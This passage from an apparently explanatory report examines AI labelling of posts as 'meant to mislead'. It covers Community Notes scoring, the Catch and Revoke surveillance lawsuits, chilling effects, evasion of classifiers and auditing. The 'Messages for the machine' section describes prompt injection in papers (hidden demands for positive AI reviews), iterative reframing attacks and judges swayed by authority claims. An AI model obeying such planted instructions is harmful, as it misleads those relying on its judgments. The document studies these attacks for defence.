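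The policy was also a labelling scheme, though officials applied it instead of software. Like MALINT, it had an overly broad category. "Censorship" could describe a foreign regulator who threatens an American company, but the officers' instructions extended it to people who only measure how platforms enforce their rules. Similarly, "undermining public institutions" can cover both a hostile campaign and a mistaken reporter. The administration and the fact-checkers would disagree about almost everything else, but each wrote a category broad enough to include sincere opponents.

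A court checked this policy about 14 months after its announcement. But an author wrongly labelled on a platform would seldom have a coalition to bring the case.

### How X's Community Notes decides

X has tried to take the decision away from any single judge. In its Community Notes programme, contributors write short notes that add context to a post, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X uses bridging, a method that rewards approval from people who usually disagree, because a simple majority would favour whichever political side had more raters.

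The core of the system is a model that predicts the rating a contributor *u* will give to a note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to find notes helpful.
- i_u is the generosity of this rater compared with others.
- f_u is the rater's leaning and f_n is the note's. Their product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.
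- i_n is the note's own score, the approval left over when the other terms have explained what they can.

The software calculates leanings without any input about people's politics. Every hour, it finds the values that best fit all the ratings together, across about 1.5 million raters and 3 million notes. These leanings closely match political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive values on the right, according to Li and Bakker (2026) in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

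Suppose two notes appear under the parent's post. Note A reads "This account is trying to scare parents". Note B reads "The trial is running, and the public register lists it as active". Thirty people rate both notes, 25 with a leaning of +0.8 and five with a leaning of −0.8. Assume μ is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous.

| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings from the 25 | All helpful | All helpful |
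| Ratings from the five | All not helpful | All helpful |
| Plain approval | 83% | 100% |
| Note's leaning (f_n) | 0.625 | 0 |
| Note's score (i_n) | 0.20 | 0.70 |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.625) = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − (0.8 × 0.625) = 0 for the smaller one, which matches the ratings exactly. The leanings explain most of the approval, so the score is only 0.20. Adding another thousand raters from the larger group would raise plain approval to 99.5% but leave the score unchanged.

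A note normally needs a score of at least 0.40 and a leaning between −0.5 and +0.5 to appear publicly, and Note A meets neither condition. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the system marks a note as not helpful if it scores −0.08 or below. Notes that score between −0.08 and 0.40 wait for more ratings.

The example leaves out that the system also pulls each score towards zero until enough ratings arrive, as if the note had started with about nine ratings that showed no helpfulness. With *k* real ratings, the score becomes the average leftover approval × *k* ÷ (*k* + 8.97). Laprevotte (2026) derives this formula in *Needs More Ratings*. After ten unanimous ratings, Note B would score 0.37 and stay hidden. It would pass 0.40 at the twelfth.

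### How many notes readers see

X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that contributors created between November 2025 and August 2026, or 10.7%. Many of the others seem to have had too few ratings rather than too little approval. In a reconstruction of the core model, Laprevotte found 529,847 waiting notes that failed only on the score, and about a third of them had enough average approval but too few ratings. Among those stuck notes that were at least 180 days old, 69% received no more ratings from established raters after the third day.

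Laprevotte then tested another rule, which publishes a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence behind five notes that X had already published. Using this rule in addition to X's decisions would have published 39% more notes. Raters whom X had shown notes at random found 86% of the additions helpful, compared with 91% for everything X published. The community supplies the ratings, but the designer of the formula decides how many of the notes the public sees.

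Outsiders could discover this because X releases its code and its ratings. Laprevotte also found that an extra rating in a note's favour can lower its score if the rating is less enthusiastic than the model requires, which X's contributors would probably not expect. Meta runs a closed system based on the same idea and has reported publishing 6% of proposed notes, but nobody outside the company can rerun those decisions as they can X's. People can criticise X's formula because it is public, but they have no vote on it.

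AI now writes much of what the raters judge. X has let outside developers' software propose notes since September 2025, but the largest participant is X's own AI writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 X's AI writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of the ratings. The number of notes shown each day has grown by 86% since AI writers joined. The researchers work on Community Notes, so they were measuring their own product. Some of the growth may come from a second scoring model, added in late 2025, that publishes notes with fewer ratings.

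Among posts with a public note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that contributors were satisfied with the AI's version. It could equally mean that no human would have written a note even without the AI's.

Independent evidence also favours AI. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters on the left, right and centre all found the AI notes helpful more often, though the advantage shrank towards the extremes, particularly on the right. Raters' tags suggest that they found the language more neutral and the sources better. Yet X showed only 13% of the AI notes, against 18% of the human ones. At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to come later, and the notes collected a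 median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

Humans still decide which notes appear, but X's AI note writer includes a model trained on past notes to predict what raters will find helpful. Software also deletes a proposed note after as few as three ratings if the note looks sure to fail. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a feature X added in February 2026, in which its chatbot Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions.

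### Why agreement is not evidence of intent

Intent labels could be settled in the same way. Software would propose "meant to mislead", and the label would be published only if people on both sides approved. This would prevent a partisan majority from labelling its opponents liars, but it would not show what the author meant.

Raters who agree on a factual note can usually check it. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. Anyone can consult the register cited in Note B, so a rater who dislikes the conclusion can still confirm it. Raters have no such source for Note A. If many accounts post the same false sentence and most of them believe it, raters from both sides might still agree that all of them meant to mislead, and the label would get an excellent score despite being wrong about most of the accounts.

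Bridging also corrects for only one kind of disagreement. X's model places everybody on a single line, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes its two ends as camps that both have to approve. The leaning terms capture a prejudice that divides the camps, so it does little harm. But if both camps share a prejudice, such as hearing hostility in a dialect that few raters on either side speak, it ends up in the note's score, where the formula would count it as helpfulness.

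X's entry test for AI note writers also discourages notes about motives. Before X lets outside software publish notes, it checks whether the software's notes address the claims in a post without adding opinion. A note saying "This account is trying to scare parents" would probably score badly.

Bridging might be more useful earlier, when designers are writing the labelling scheme. Raters from both camps could read sample articles and say whether "undermining public institutions" fairly describes what each one does. If only one side ever thinks so, the category reflects a political disagreement, and its designers could learn this before applying it to anyone's work.

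## Do authors silence themselves?

A labelling scheme can silence authors it never labels. An author who expects a system to mislabel a post, or to label it correctly and penalise it, may not write it. Counts of false positives don't include these unwritten posts.

The best-documented example is Catch and Revoke, a US State Department effort. Axios reported in March 2025 that it would use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas. Two lawsuits have since produced testimony and survey figures about people who stopped speaking, but much less information about the AI.

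### What officials did and what software may have done

In February 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent more than 200 diplomatic posts the cable that gave the programme its name. It told consular officers to monitor visa holders, including those inside the United States, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* is the fullest account of what followed, written by Young (2025), a federal judge who heard 15 witnesses over nine days.

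Early in March, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told its intelligence office to investigate campus protesters. Peter Hatch, who ran the office, testified that DHS leaders had directed him to Canary Mission, a website that names people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Hatch's office took analysts off counterterrorism and cyber intelligence to review the more than 5,000 names on the site, and they wrote reports on fewer than 5%. Another DHS division turned the reports into letters to the State Department. A senior official there decided whether to revoke a visa, and Rubio personally decided the cases of permanent residents.

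The process described at the trial therefore relied on people who checked names from a private group's list. The analysts had to look for support for a terrorist organisation, but nobody gave them a definition of such support. Hatch testified that an analyst "looks for indicators, does not make the judgment".

John Armstrong, the State Department's senior consular official, had to make the judgment. In *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Clarke, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), write that he had no formal guidance on what counted as antisemitism or support for terrorism. He regarded calling Israel an "apartheid state" as a possible ground for deportation.

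The file on Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, contained an opinion piece she had co-written criticising the university's president for rejecting student resolutions, some of them on divestment. According to the memo that recommended revoking her visa, DHS had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public support for a terrorist organisation. Armstrong approved the recommendation, and plain-clothes agents, nearly all of them masked, arrested her on the street. A video of the arrest circulated widely.

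Most claims about the role of software are allegations. The three labour unions that brought the second lawsuit allege in their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) that the government uses automated tools and AI to search noncitizens' posts for views it dislikes. The government's lawyers, Clayton and Jude, reply in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that there is no single programme and that agencies "use different technologies for different purposes". They add that surveillance technology did not identify the three permanent residents whose cases the unions cite. No one has proven that an AI system's output led to any arrest, or established how often such a system is wrong.

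The government acknowledges that it checks social media. In March 2025 Rubio ordered consular officers to refer certain student and exchange applicants for a mandatory check, and in June the State Department began telling all student and exchange applicants to make their profiles public. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides on work permits and naturalisation, reported 12,502 individual checks in the 2025 fiscal year. Clayton and Jude stress that Rubio's March cable lets officers revoke a visa only if specific information shows the holder is ineligible, not on suspicion.

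One instruction required officers to consider whether a private account, or no online presence, affected the credibility of visa applicants connected with Harvard. An applicant who made an account private for fear of being misread could therefore seem to be hiding something.

### The professors' case

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association filed *AAUP v. Rubio* in March 2025. At the trial that July, professors who were not US citizens described what they had stopped doing.

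Megan Hyska drafted an opinion piece critical of the Trump administration but decided not to publish it. Bernhard Nickel, of Harvard, stopped attending protests, signing public letters and writing on such subjects, and cancelled a trip to see his terminally ill brother. Nadje Al-Ali, who teaches Middle East studies at Brown University, stopped signing open letters, declined a public leadership role and dropped research projects on Palestine. The Middle East Studies Association received noticeably fewer submissions for its annual meeting and, Clarke and colleagues report, expected to end the year with about 10% fewer members than it had forecast. Some members of the American Association of University Professors who used to speak at online meetings stayed away or kept their cameras off.

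This testimony is stronger evidence than a general statement of fear, because the witnesses named particular things they had given up, had a record of doing them before, and faced questions from the government's lawyers. Young found them credible. But the associations chose the witnesses, so the testimony can't show how common such silence was. The trial may also have missed the most frightened people, because Young refused to let witnesses testify anonymously, although he forbade retaliation against them.

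On 30 September 2025 Young ruled that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. He found by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than a civil case normally requires, that Rubio and the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, had set out to chill the professors' speech. The court inferred the officials' intent from their public statements, internal files and sworn answers, and the officials could contest the conclusion.

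In January 2026 Young declared the policy unlawful and set it aside. He imposed a sanction meant to protect the associations' noncitizen members from retaliation, but did not issue the injunction that the associations had requested. Both sides appealed. In April the appeals court suspended the sanction while it considers the case, and the associations did not object. In August the associations asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling and add an injunction. They argue that setting the policy aside changes little because the government denies having had one.

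According to Clarke and colleagues, the government does not dispute Young's findings of fact. It argues that the professors' fears are subjective and unreasonable, that officials have not targeted any of them, and that they would face the same immigration laws whatever happened to the policy. The associations reply that a threat can silence people even if no one carries it out. They cite the Supreme Court's remark in another 2026 case that the value of a sword of Damocles "is that it hangs—not that it drops".

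### The unions' case

The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) filed *United Auto Workers v. Department of State* in October 2025. About 120,000 UAW members work in higher education. The unions' case is broader than the professors' because it concerns online surveillance as well as arrests. It also includes figures from surveys in which each union asked members whether they knew of the surveillance and whether it had changed their use of social media.

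| Union | Members who answered | Already knew of the surveillance | Changed their social media use, among those who knew | Changed their social media use, among noncitizens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAW | Over 1,000 | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) |
| CWA | 223 | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| AFT | 1,655 | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |

In total, 264 of the 320 noncitizens (83%) reported a change. Members most often held back criticism of the Trump administration or the Israeli government, or support for Palestinians. Some also went to fewer union meetings and protests, though others reported becoming more active in the union.

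The results show that many of the people who answered said they had changed what they posted, but they can't give the rate among all members. A survey about government surveillance is likely to attract people who worry about it, though the most worried may have avoided putting an answer in writing. The percentages for all members also leave out anyone who hadn't heard of the surveillance. Counting every AFT member who answered lowers the share who changed their behaviour from 33% to 20%. There is also no comparison group to show what members would have posted without the surveillance, and people may blame a well-known threat for a decision that had several causes.

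Clayton and Jude had a legal reason to attack the surveys. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means showing an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. Fear counts as an injury only if it is objectively reasonable. Clayton and Jude objected that the surveys did not record what each member had wanted to say, exactly what they had changed or what they thought the programme was. The agencies' checks covered people applying for visas or other immigration benefits, but most members who reported a change were US citizens, whom no agency could deport.

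That last point works better as an argument about standing than as evidence that citizens kept speaking. Of the 332 AFT members who changed their behaviour, 270 said they feared scrutiny of themselves or of relatives, colleagues and others close to them, and 122 of those 270 were worried about international students they knew. A citizen can reasonably worry that an online exchange will draw attention to a foreign friend.

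The government also argued that immigration law requires deportation challenges to go through immigration courts, and that unions have no special expertise in immigrants' speech. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the lawsuit on 1 October 2026, according to EFF (2026), the digital-rights group that represents the unions. The ruling gives the unions a chance to prove their case, but it doesn't establish that AI scanned anybody's posts or that the surveys are sound.

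### Watched, misread or deported

An older lawsuit shows how hard it is to bring a case against surveillance alone. In December 2019 two organisations that support documentary filmmakers challenged a rule requiring nearly all visa applicants to list the social media accounts they had used in the previous five years, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Doc Society v. Rubio*. In June 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held that they lacked standing. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that, in the court's view, even if the rule had harmed the organisations, they had not shown that winning would repair the harm. The decision therefore isn't evidence that filmmakers kept speaking freely.

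In 2009 a federal court in New York rejected a challenge to a wiretapping law because the plaintiffs had shown only a "purely subjective fear" that the government was listening, according to a summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In Young's case, by contrast, the government had arrested people whose speech resembled the plaintiffs' own.

People who silence themselves may fear being watched, misread or deported, and the lawsuits over Catch and Revoke involve all three fears. Better intent-labelling software would address only the fear of being misread.

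| Cause | What the author fears | Would a more accurate classifier help? | Evidence in these cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being watched | An official reads and keeps the post | No | Rules requiring applicants to list accounts and make them public |
| Being misread | A label the post doesn't deserve | Yes | Undefined terms and the file on Öztürk |
| Being deported | Arrest, or the loss of a visa or green card | Only if the label was wrong | Witnesses who fell silent after seeing the arrests |

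A student who condemns Hamas but criticises Israel's conduct of the war has reason to welcome a more accurate classifier, because the student fears that software will mistake this criticism for support for Hamas. But greater accuracy makes punishment more certain for a student who holds exactly the views officials are looking for and has broken no law. Shaheed's argument from freedom of thought applies to the second student, because on that view the penalty is wrong even when the label is right.

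The professors' testimony suggests that they silenced themselves mainly for fear of deportation. Nickel called Öztürk's arrest "the turning point", and Hyska withheld the opinion piece after learning that the government was apparently detaining Öztürk over one. Neither account depends on AI. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than one in 20 of the people on the list, so the risk to any one person may have been low, though higher for noncitizens, whom the analysts were looking for. Even a low risk is enough to deter someone who could lose a career and a home for the sake of adding one more signature to an open letter.

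Misreading contributed too, because Rubio's statements didn't make clear which sentences in an opinion piece were safe. He told reporters that the government would not revoke a visa over a complaint about paper straws. When a reporter asked whether Öztürk had done any of the things he had listed, such as taking over buildings, he replied that her activities met his standard, which covered people "supportive of movements that run counter to the foreign policy".

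The unions' complaint lists other views that they say the government disfavours, including comments that officials regard as "making light of" the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Whether a joke makes light of something depends heavily on what its author meant, so satirists would have particular reason to fear being misread.

The lawsuits can't show how much the cables, the account checks and the arrests each contributed, because all three came within a few weeks. Someone who deleted an account that spring could have been reacting to any of them.

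### Measuring what people don't say

Researchers have better evidence on the effect of being watched. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the revelations. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

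These studies measured what people did, so they avoid the main weakness of the unions' surveys. They also come closest to isolating the effect of surveillance, because people learned from the news that the government was watching but faced no new punishment for reading about terrorism. They suggest that a fear which courts dismiss as subjective can still change behaviour. But they measured reading and searching, which surveillance may affect differently from publishing under one's own name. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, so the estimated size of the effect depends on the comparison used. Both studies are now old, and neither involved software that judges motives.

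The legal scholar Leslie Kendrick raised a more general objection in *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013). Courts often justify requiring proof of a speaker's intent by arguing that people would otherwise withhold lawful speech. Kendrick objected that this argument rests on guesses about how much speech people withhold and how much of it the requirement would bring back. The Supreme Court later relied on the argument Kendrick had criticized in Counterman's case, although nobody had measured how many lawful speakers its recklessness rule would reassure, or how many people who made real threats would escape punishment.

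Her objection applies to both sides of the debate about intent labels. Opponents can't assume that a label will silence many people, and an operator can't treat a lack of complaints as proof that nobody fell silent. The objection is weaker against cases like Hyska's, where the unpublished article exists and became an exhibit at the trial. Such cases prove that some speech disappeared, but they can't be used to estimate the total.

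Researchers can come closer to an estimate by comparing what the same authors posted before and after a policy began, on subjects it affects and subjects it doesn't. If foreign students wrote less about Gaza but as much as before about football, while citizens' posts on both subjects stayed level, surveillance or the threat of deportation would be a likely explanation. If citizens withdrew too, as the unions' surveys suggest, the comparison would understate the effect. The data would also exclude deleted and private accounts, which may belong to the people most affected.

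### Labels without a government penalty

None of this shows how authors would react if a platform labelled their posts "meant to mislead" without government involvement. There is very little direct evidence. The nearest example is Substack's scan button, but it checks for AI writing, and the reports about it describe writers' fears, not articles they decided not to publish.

The three causes might work differently for a private label. Readers can already see a public post, so being watched adds little unless the system also uses private messages. The author can't be deported, but can lose readers, income or an account. Misreading would probably matter more, because at the error rates measured so far, an honest author who posts often is likely to be wrongly labelled eventually. People might therefore hold back because a minor penalty is likely, rather than because a severe one is possible,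 as the professors did.

A platform could test whether labelling intent makes authors silence themselves by telling a random half of its authors that it will label intent, then comparing what the two halves post. It should separately count posts that independent fact-checkers find accurate, since the platform may want fewer false posts. It should also run the test long enough to detect authors who leave. The result would still apply only to that platform's penalty, and would be weak evidence about authors who believe that a government might obtain the labels.

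## How authors can game the labels

Some authors who expect a bad label will change what the system sees without changing their intent. For example, an operative spreading a false claim about a vaccine trial could reword it, get someone else to post it, or add text meant to influence the labelling software. Opponents can also try to get a bad label attached to an author who doesn't deserve it.

### Deceivers who write like reporters

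An author can make a false claim sound like neutral reporting by rewording it. For example, "They have halted the vaccine trial, and nobody will say why" sounds alarmed, but the same false claim sounds like a news agency report when reworded as "The organisers have halted the vaccine trial and have not given a reason". A language model can do this kind of rewriting for a few cents per article.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested how style rewriting affects three small open models' ability to classify news articles from three collections as real or fake. A language model rewrote the fake articles in the style of CNN or The New York Times and the real ones in the style of a tabloid, without changing the facts. On average, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level. The most damaging set of rewrites pushed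 every model below chance on every collection. Llama 3 8B, for example, fell from 87% to 37% accuracy on one collection, while its confidence stayed near 95%.

Because that test changed true and false articles at once, we can't tell which change did more harm. Singh and colleagues also compared other articles from the same collections with versions that earlier researchers had produced in neutral, objective, sensational and emotional tones. Neutral rewrites made little difference to how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Sensational and emotional rewrites cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of the original, perhaps because an alarmed tone makes every article look fake. If so, much of the harm falls on people who write emotionally about true things. The evidence is limited because the models are small, they judged truth instead of intent, and one old model, GPT-3.5, wrote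 all the tonal rewrites.

Other detectors have the same weakness. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) found that more fake articles passed as real after a neutral rewrite, and that detectors were more likely to label emotional articles fake, whether positive or negative. All four detectors in *MANTIS* (2026) scored lower after at least one change of style, emotion or encouragement to share. The most damaging change differed between detectors, so an operator who fixes one weakness may leave another.

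### Cues that shifted the verdict

Wu and colleagues tested such cues on DeceptionDecoded. A professional tone made misleading captions harder to detect, and a matching photograph could also make a weak model miss more of them. GPT-4o mini detected 36.8% of the subtly misleading captions when given the caption and a trustworthy article, but only 18.8% when also given the picture. The stronger GPT-4o improved with the picture, from 63.4% to 70.2%.

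The largest shifts came from a single sentence in the prompt. The trusting hint said that the item came from reputable outlets and was unlikely to contain intentional distortions. The sceptical hint, which led to the extra false alarms described earlier, said that distortions were likely. The table gives percentages for captions and pictures together.

| Model | Distorted items caught, no hint | Distorted items caught, trusting hint | Faithful items cleared, no hint | Faithful items cleared, sceptical hint |
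| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 29.3 | 82.3 | 61.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.7 | 49.3 | 86.1 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.0 | 43.2 | 86.3 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.4 | 6.4 | 95.1 | 50.4 |

The hints changed how often GPT-4o flagged items, but hardly changed how well it distinguished distorted items from faithful ones. With the trusting hint, it flagged 29% of the distorted items and 3% of the faithful ones. The figures were 71% and 18% with no hint, and 88% and 39% with the sceptical hint. The corresponding values of d′, a standard measure of how well a judge separates two groups, were 1.40, 1.48 and 1.44.

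Authors don't normally write the operator's prompt, and these models date from 2025 or earlier. But the pro-Russian campaign that impersonated French news outlets was trying to create the same impression as the trusting hint. If a system gives the model a site's name, a false name might have much the same effect, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

### Sincere people who pass it on

The operative can also avoid the label without changing a word of the sentence. If the operative posts it in a parents' group and members who believe it share it, those members mean to inform, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would not apply the label to their posts.

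In the earlier example, operatives run 20 of the 100 accounts that post the sentence. If another 900 people share it in good faith, operatives make up 2% of those posting. A perfect system would label 20 copies "meant to mislead" and leave 980 copies of the same falsehood without a label. If the system's operator labelled every copy, it would wrongly accuse 980 people. A correction attached to the claim, or a note about where the claim started, would fit all 1,000 copies.

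### Getting an opponent labelled

Opponents could provoke an author into an angry reply, then report the reply without the provocation. Detectors also tend to misclassify emotional replies.

Mass reporting doesn't require a reply. Meta (2021) defines it as people working together to report an account or post so that the platform wrongly removes it. That year the company took down a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. According to Techdirt's *Twitter Admits It Messed Up Suspending Accounts Under New Policy* (2021), Twitter admitted that it had mistakenly suspended accounts after "coordinated and malicious reports" against anti-extremism researchers and journalists.

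The Los Angeles Times' *Inside TikTok's mass reporting problem* (2021) describes programs that let one user send TikTok many reports. The maker of one program, who claimed to be a 14-year-old from Denmark, wanted to get rid of people who spread false information, so even a false report may come from someone who means well.

In March 2026 Adonay Berhane, Ethiopia's most-followed TikTok creator, had many videos removed for rule violations and alleged that the cause was coordinated reports meant to trigger automated moderation, according to Inform Africa's *When AI Moderation Becomes a Weapon* (2026). In *The weaponization of platform governance*, Meisner (2023) interviewed creators who had been mass-reported and describes them as having few places to turn for help.

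These cases involve ordinary platform rules. Intent labels could be easier to manipulate, because a judgment about motive depends heavily on background. Wu and Shi's experiment with a grudge suggests that a comment from whoever reports a post could decide the verdict. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) found that outside comments that added no facts reversed about a third of a decision model's correct verdicts. Asking the model again without the comments, and rejecting any change that depended on them, was a simple and effective defence. An operator could do the same with users' reports, but this would not help when the persuasion is in the author's own post, which the system has to read.

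Authors can also game labels through appeals. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that language models used as judges gave stable verdicts when researchers repeated the question, but often reversed them when challenged, especially with a claim of authority. Practised deceivers may argue more confidently than honest authors, such as a confused parent, and so win more appeals.

### Messages for the machine

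In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions to AI systems, which authors had added in case a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Ten only demanded a positive review, while three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number is probably higher, since authors could remove the text before posting a paper publicly.

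Some authors defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin answers that a real trap wouldn't need to ask for praise. But the near-identical wording suggests that people copied it from one another, so Lin doesn't conclude that every author set out to cheat. Lin calls it a questionable research practice, which describes the conduct "without imputing intent".

Newer models vary widely in how well they resist hidden instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) put a hidden demand for a positive review into 898 conference papers and had 12 models review them. Among papers that had first scored below 8 out of 10, the demand raised about 76% of Gemini 3 Flash's scores, 9.5% of GPT-5.4's, and between 10% and 20% of GPT-5-mini's, depending on the conference.

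GPT-5-mini was much easier to sway with visible text. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a program that revised a paper's framing, such as its abstract and discussion, without changing its methods, data or results. The program used the AI reviewer's response to each revision to guide the next, for up to eight rounds. Across GPT-5-mini and two Claude models, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least a point. Emphasizing strengths worked reliably, but arguing away weaknesses often backfired.

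A model can evidently learn to ignore a command and still be swayed by a flattering description of the same evidence. Operators can screen for hidden text by comparing the visible page with the text that software extracts, but they have no similar check for framing, which every author uses. These systems were judging quality, but an author who states a benign reason for writing might sway an intent labeller in the same way.

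### Who adapts

Professional deceivers have time to learn what a system flags, while an upset parent who posts once may not know that tone matters. People writing in a second language may have less control over tone, and asking a language model to polish the text may not help. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites earlier research in which detectors misclassified real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it.

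As deceivers adapt, a larger share of the remaining flags falls on honest authors. The earlier detector caught 82% of the 10,000 misleading posts in a million and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the rest. Suppose it catches only 20% (an invented figure) of the posts by deceivers who have learned to write neutrally.

| Deceivers who have adapted | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
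| None | 8,195 | 64,350 | 11% |
| Half | 5,098 | 64,350 | 7% |
| All | 2,000 | 64,350 | 3% |

Some honest authors would adapt too. But if all the deceivers adapted and half of the wrongly flagged posts became bland enough to avoid being flagged, precision would still be only about 6%, and the honest authors would have toned down what they had to say.

Gaming the labels has drawbacks, but they are small for someone who does it for a living and can rewrite an article for a few cents. An author may be punished if caught. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, treated hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct in 2026, so an author who used them risked more than a poor review. A sober falsehood may also alarm fewer readers than a lurid one, so an operative's client gets less of the effect they paid for.

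Behaviour and origin are harder to fake than tone. Meta says in its *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* that when it removes deceptive networks, "we focus on behavior, not content". An operative who writes flawless news prose still needs accounts, and has to hide who controls them. Account sellers do try to fake such signals. Meta (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which it thinks somebody was probably storing until they had aged. Meta found them, which supports the view that these signals are harder to fake. But a platform that catches a network this way already knows that the accounts are false, so it doesn't need a label for motive. The method also misses sincere people who have already shared the network's posts.

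Operators can also update their systems, but in one test this helped far less than they would need. *SafeReview* (2026) trained an AI reviewer against an attacker that kept improving. The reviewer's false-positive rate was 1 to 4 percentage points lower than that of a reviewer trained on a fixed set of attacks, but it was still between 37% and 45%.

### How much to reveal

Keeping the method secret gives only partial protection against gaming. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records. They conclude that hiding the model or the prompt hinders manipulators, who can still learn from the verdicts and from other models with similar preferences. They also warn that tests on fixed texts overstate a system's reliability once authors can adapt to it. An operative with spare accounts can post several versions of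 a sentence to see which ones attract a label, while the parent, who has one account, learns about the rule only when accused.

ICML, another machine-learning conference, used a detection method that still worked after it became public. Its organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any language model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000 (*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). This caught 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by such reviewers. Information about the method was public for almost the whole review period, and the organisers admit that it was easy to avoid. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and they did not judge the reviewers' intentions.

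The method could be public because the phrases for each paper were secret. An intent labeller cannot rely on secret phrases, since nobody can plant one that only a deceiver would repeat. It could only keep its prompt and thresholds secret, and outsiders need to examine those to know whether it treats some authors unfairly.

Secrecy can also lead to false accusations. NeurIPS, a third conference, planted similar instructions in 2026 but declined to discuss them in detail. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Sören Auer, a reviewer, found the hidden text in a paper, assumed that its authors had planted it and rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the objection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. He had attributed the text to the wrong people and inferred a bad motive from it.

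Researchers also have to decide how much to publish. Yang and colleagues released their attack so that developers could test AI reviewers against it. Wu and colleagues published the prompts they used to test models, withheld the ones that generated misleading news, and limited access to verified researchers. A platform could divide its material in a similar way. Honest authors need the definitions and error rates, and an operative could learn most of what these reveal from a few trial posts. The signals that link accounts run by the same person are more useful to an operative, so the platform has more reason to show them only to vetted outsiders.

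## How to test and audit a system before deployment

An operator can find most of these weaknesses before any reader sees a label, if it looks for them and decides in advance which results would stop the launch. Suppose a platform's users write a million posts about vaccines a month, and it wants to label some of them "meant to mislead". It could work through ten steps, each of which relies on the ones before it. The numerical limits in this example are invented, and a real operator would have to justify its own.

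### 1. State exactly what the label claims

"Meant to mislead" could stand for several claims, and each needs different evidence.

| What the label might claim | What would prove it wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The author knew the statement was false | Messages showing that the author believed it |
| Somebody paid the author to post it | Account and payment records |
| The post repeats a storyline from a known campaign | A comparison with the campaign's posts |
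| The post would mislead an average reader | A trial with readers |

Only some of the claims a label could make are about the author. The platform should choose one claim, write it as a single sentence, and explain how it will label satire, quotations and honest mistakes. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* proposes questions for dataset builders that are a useful starting point.

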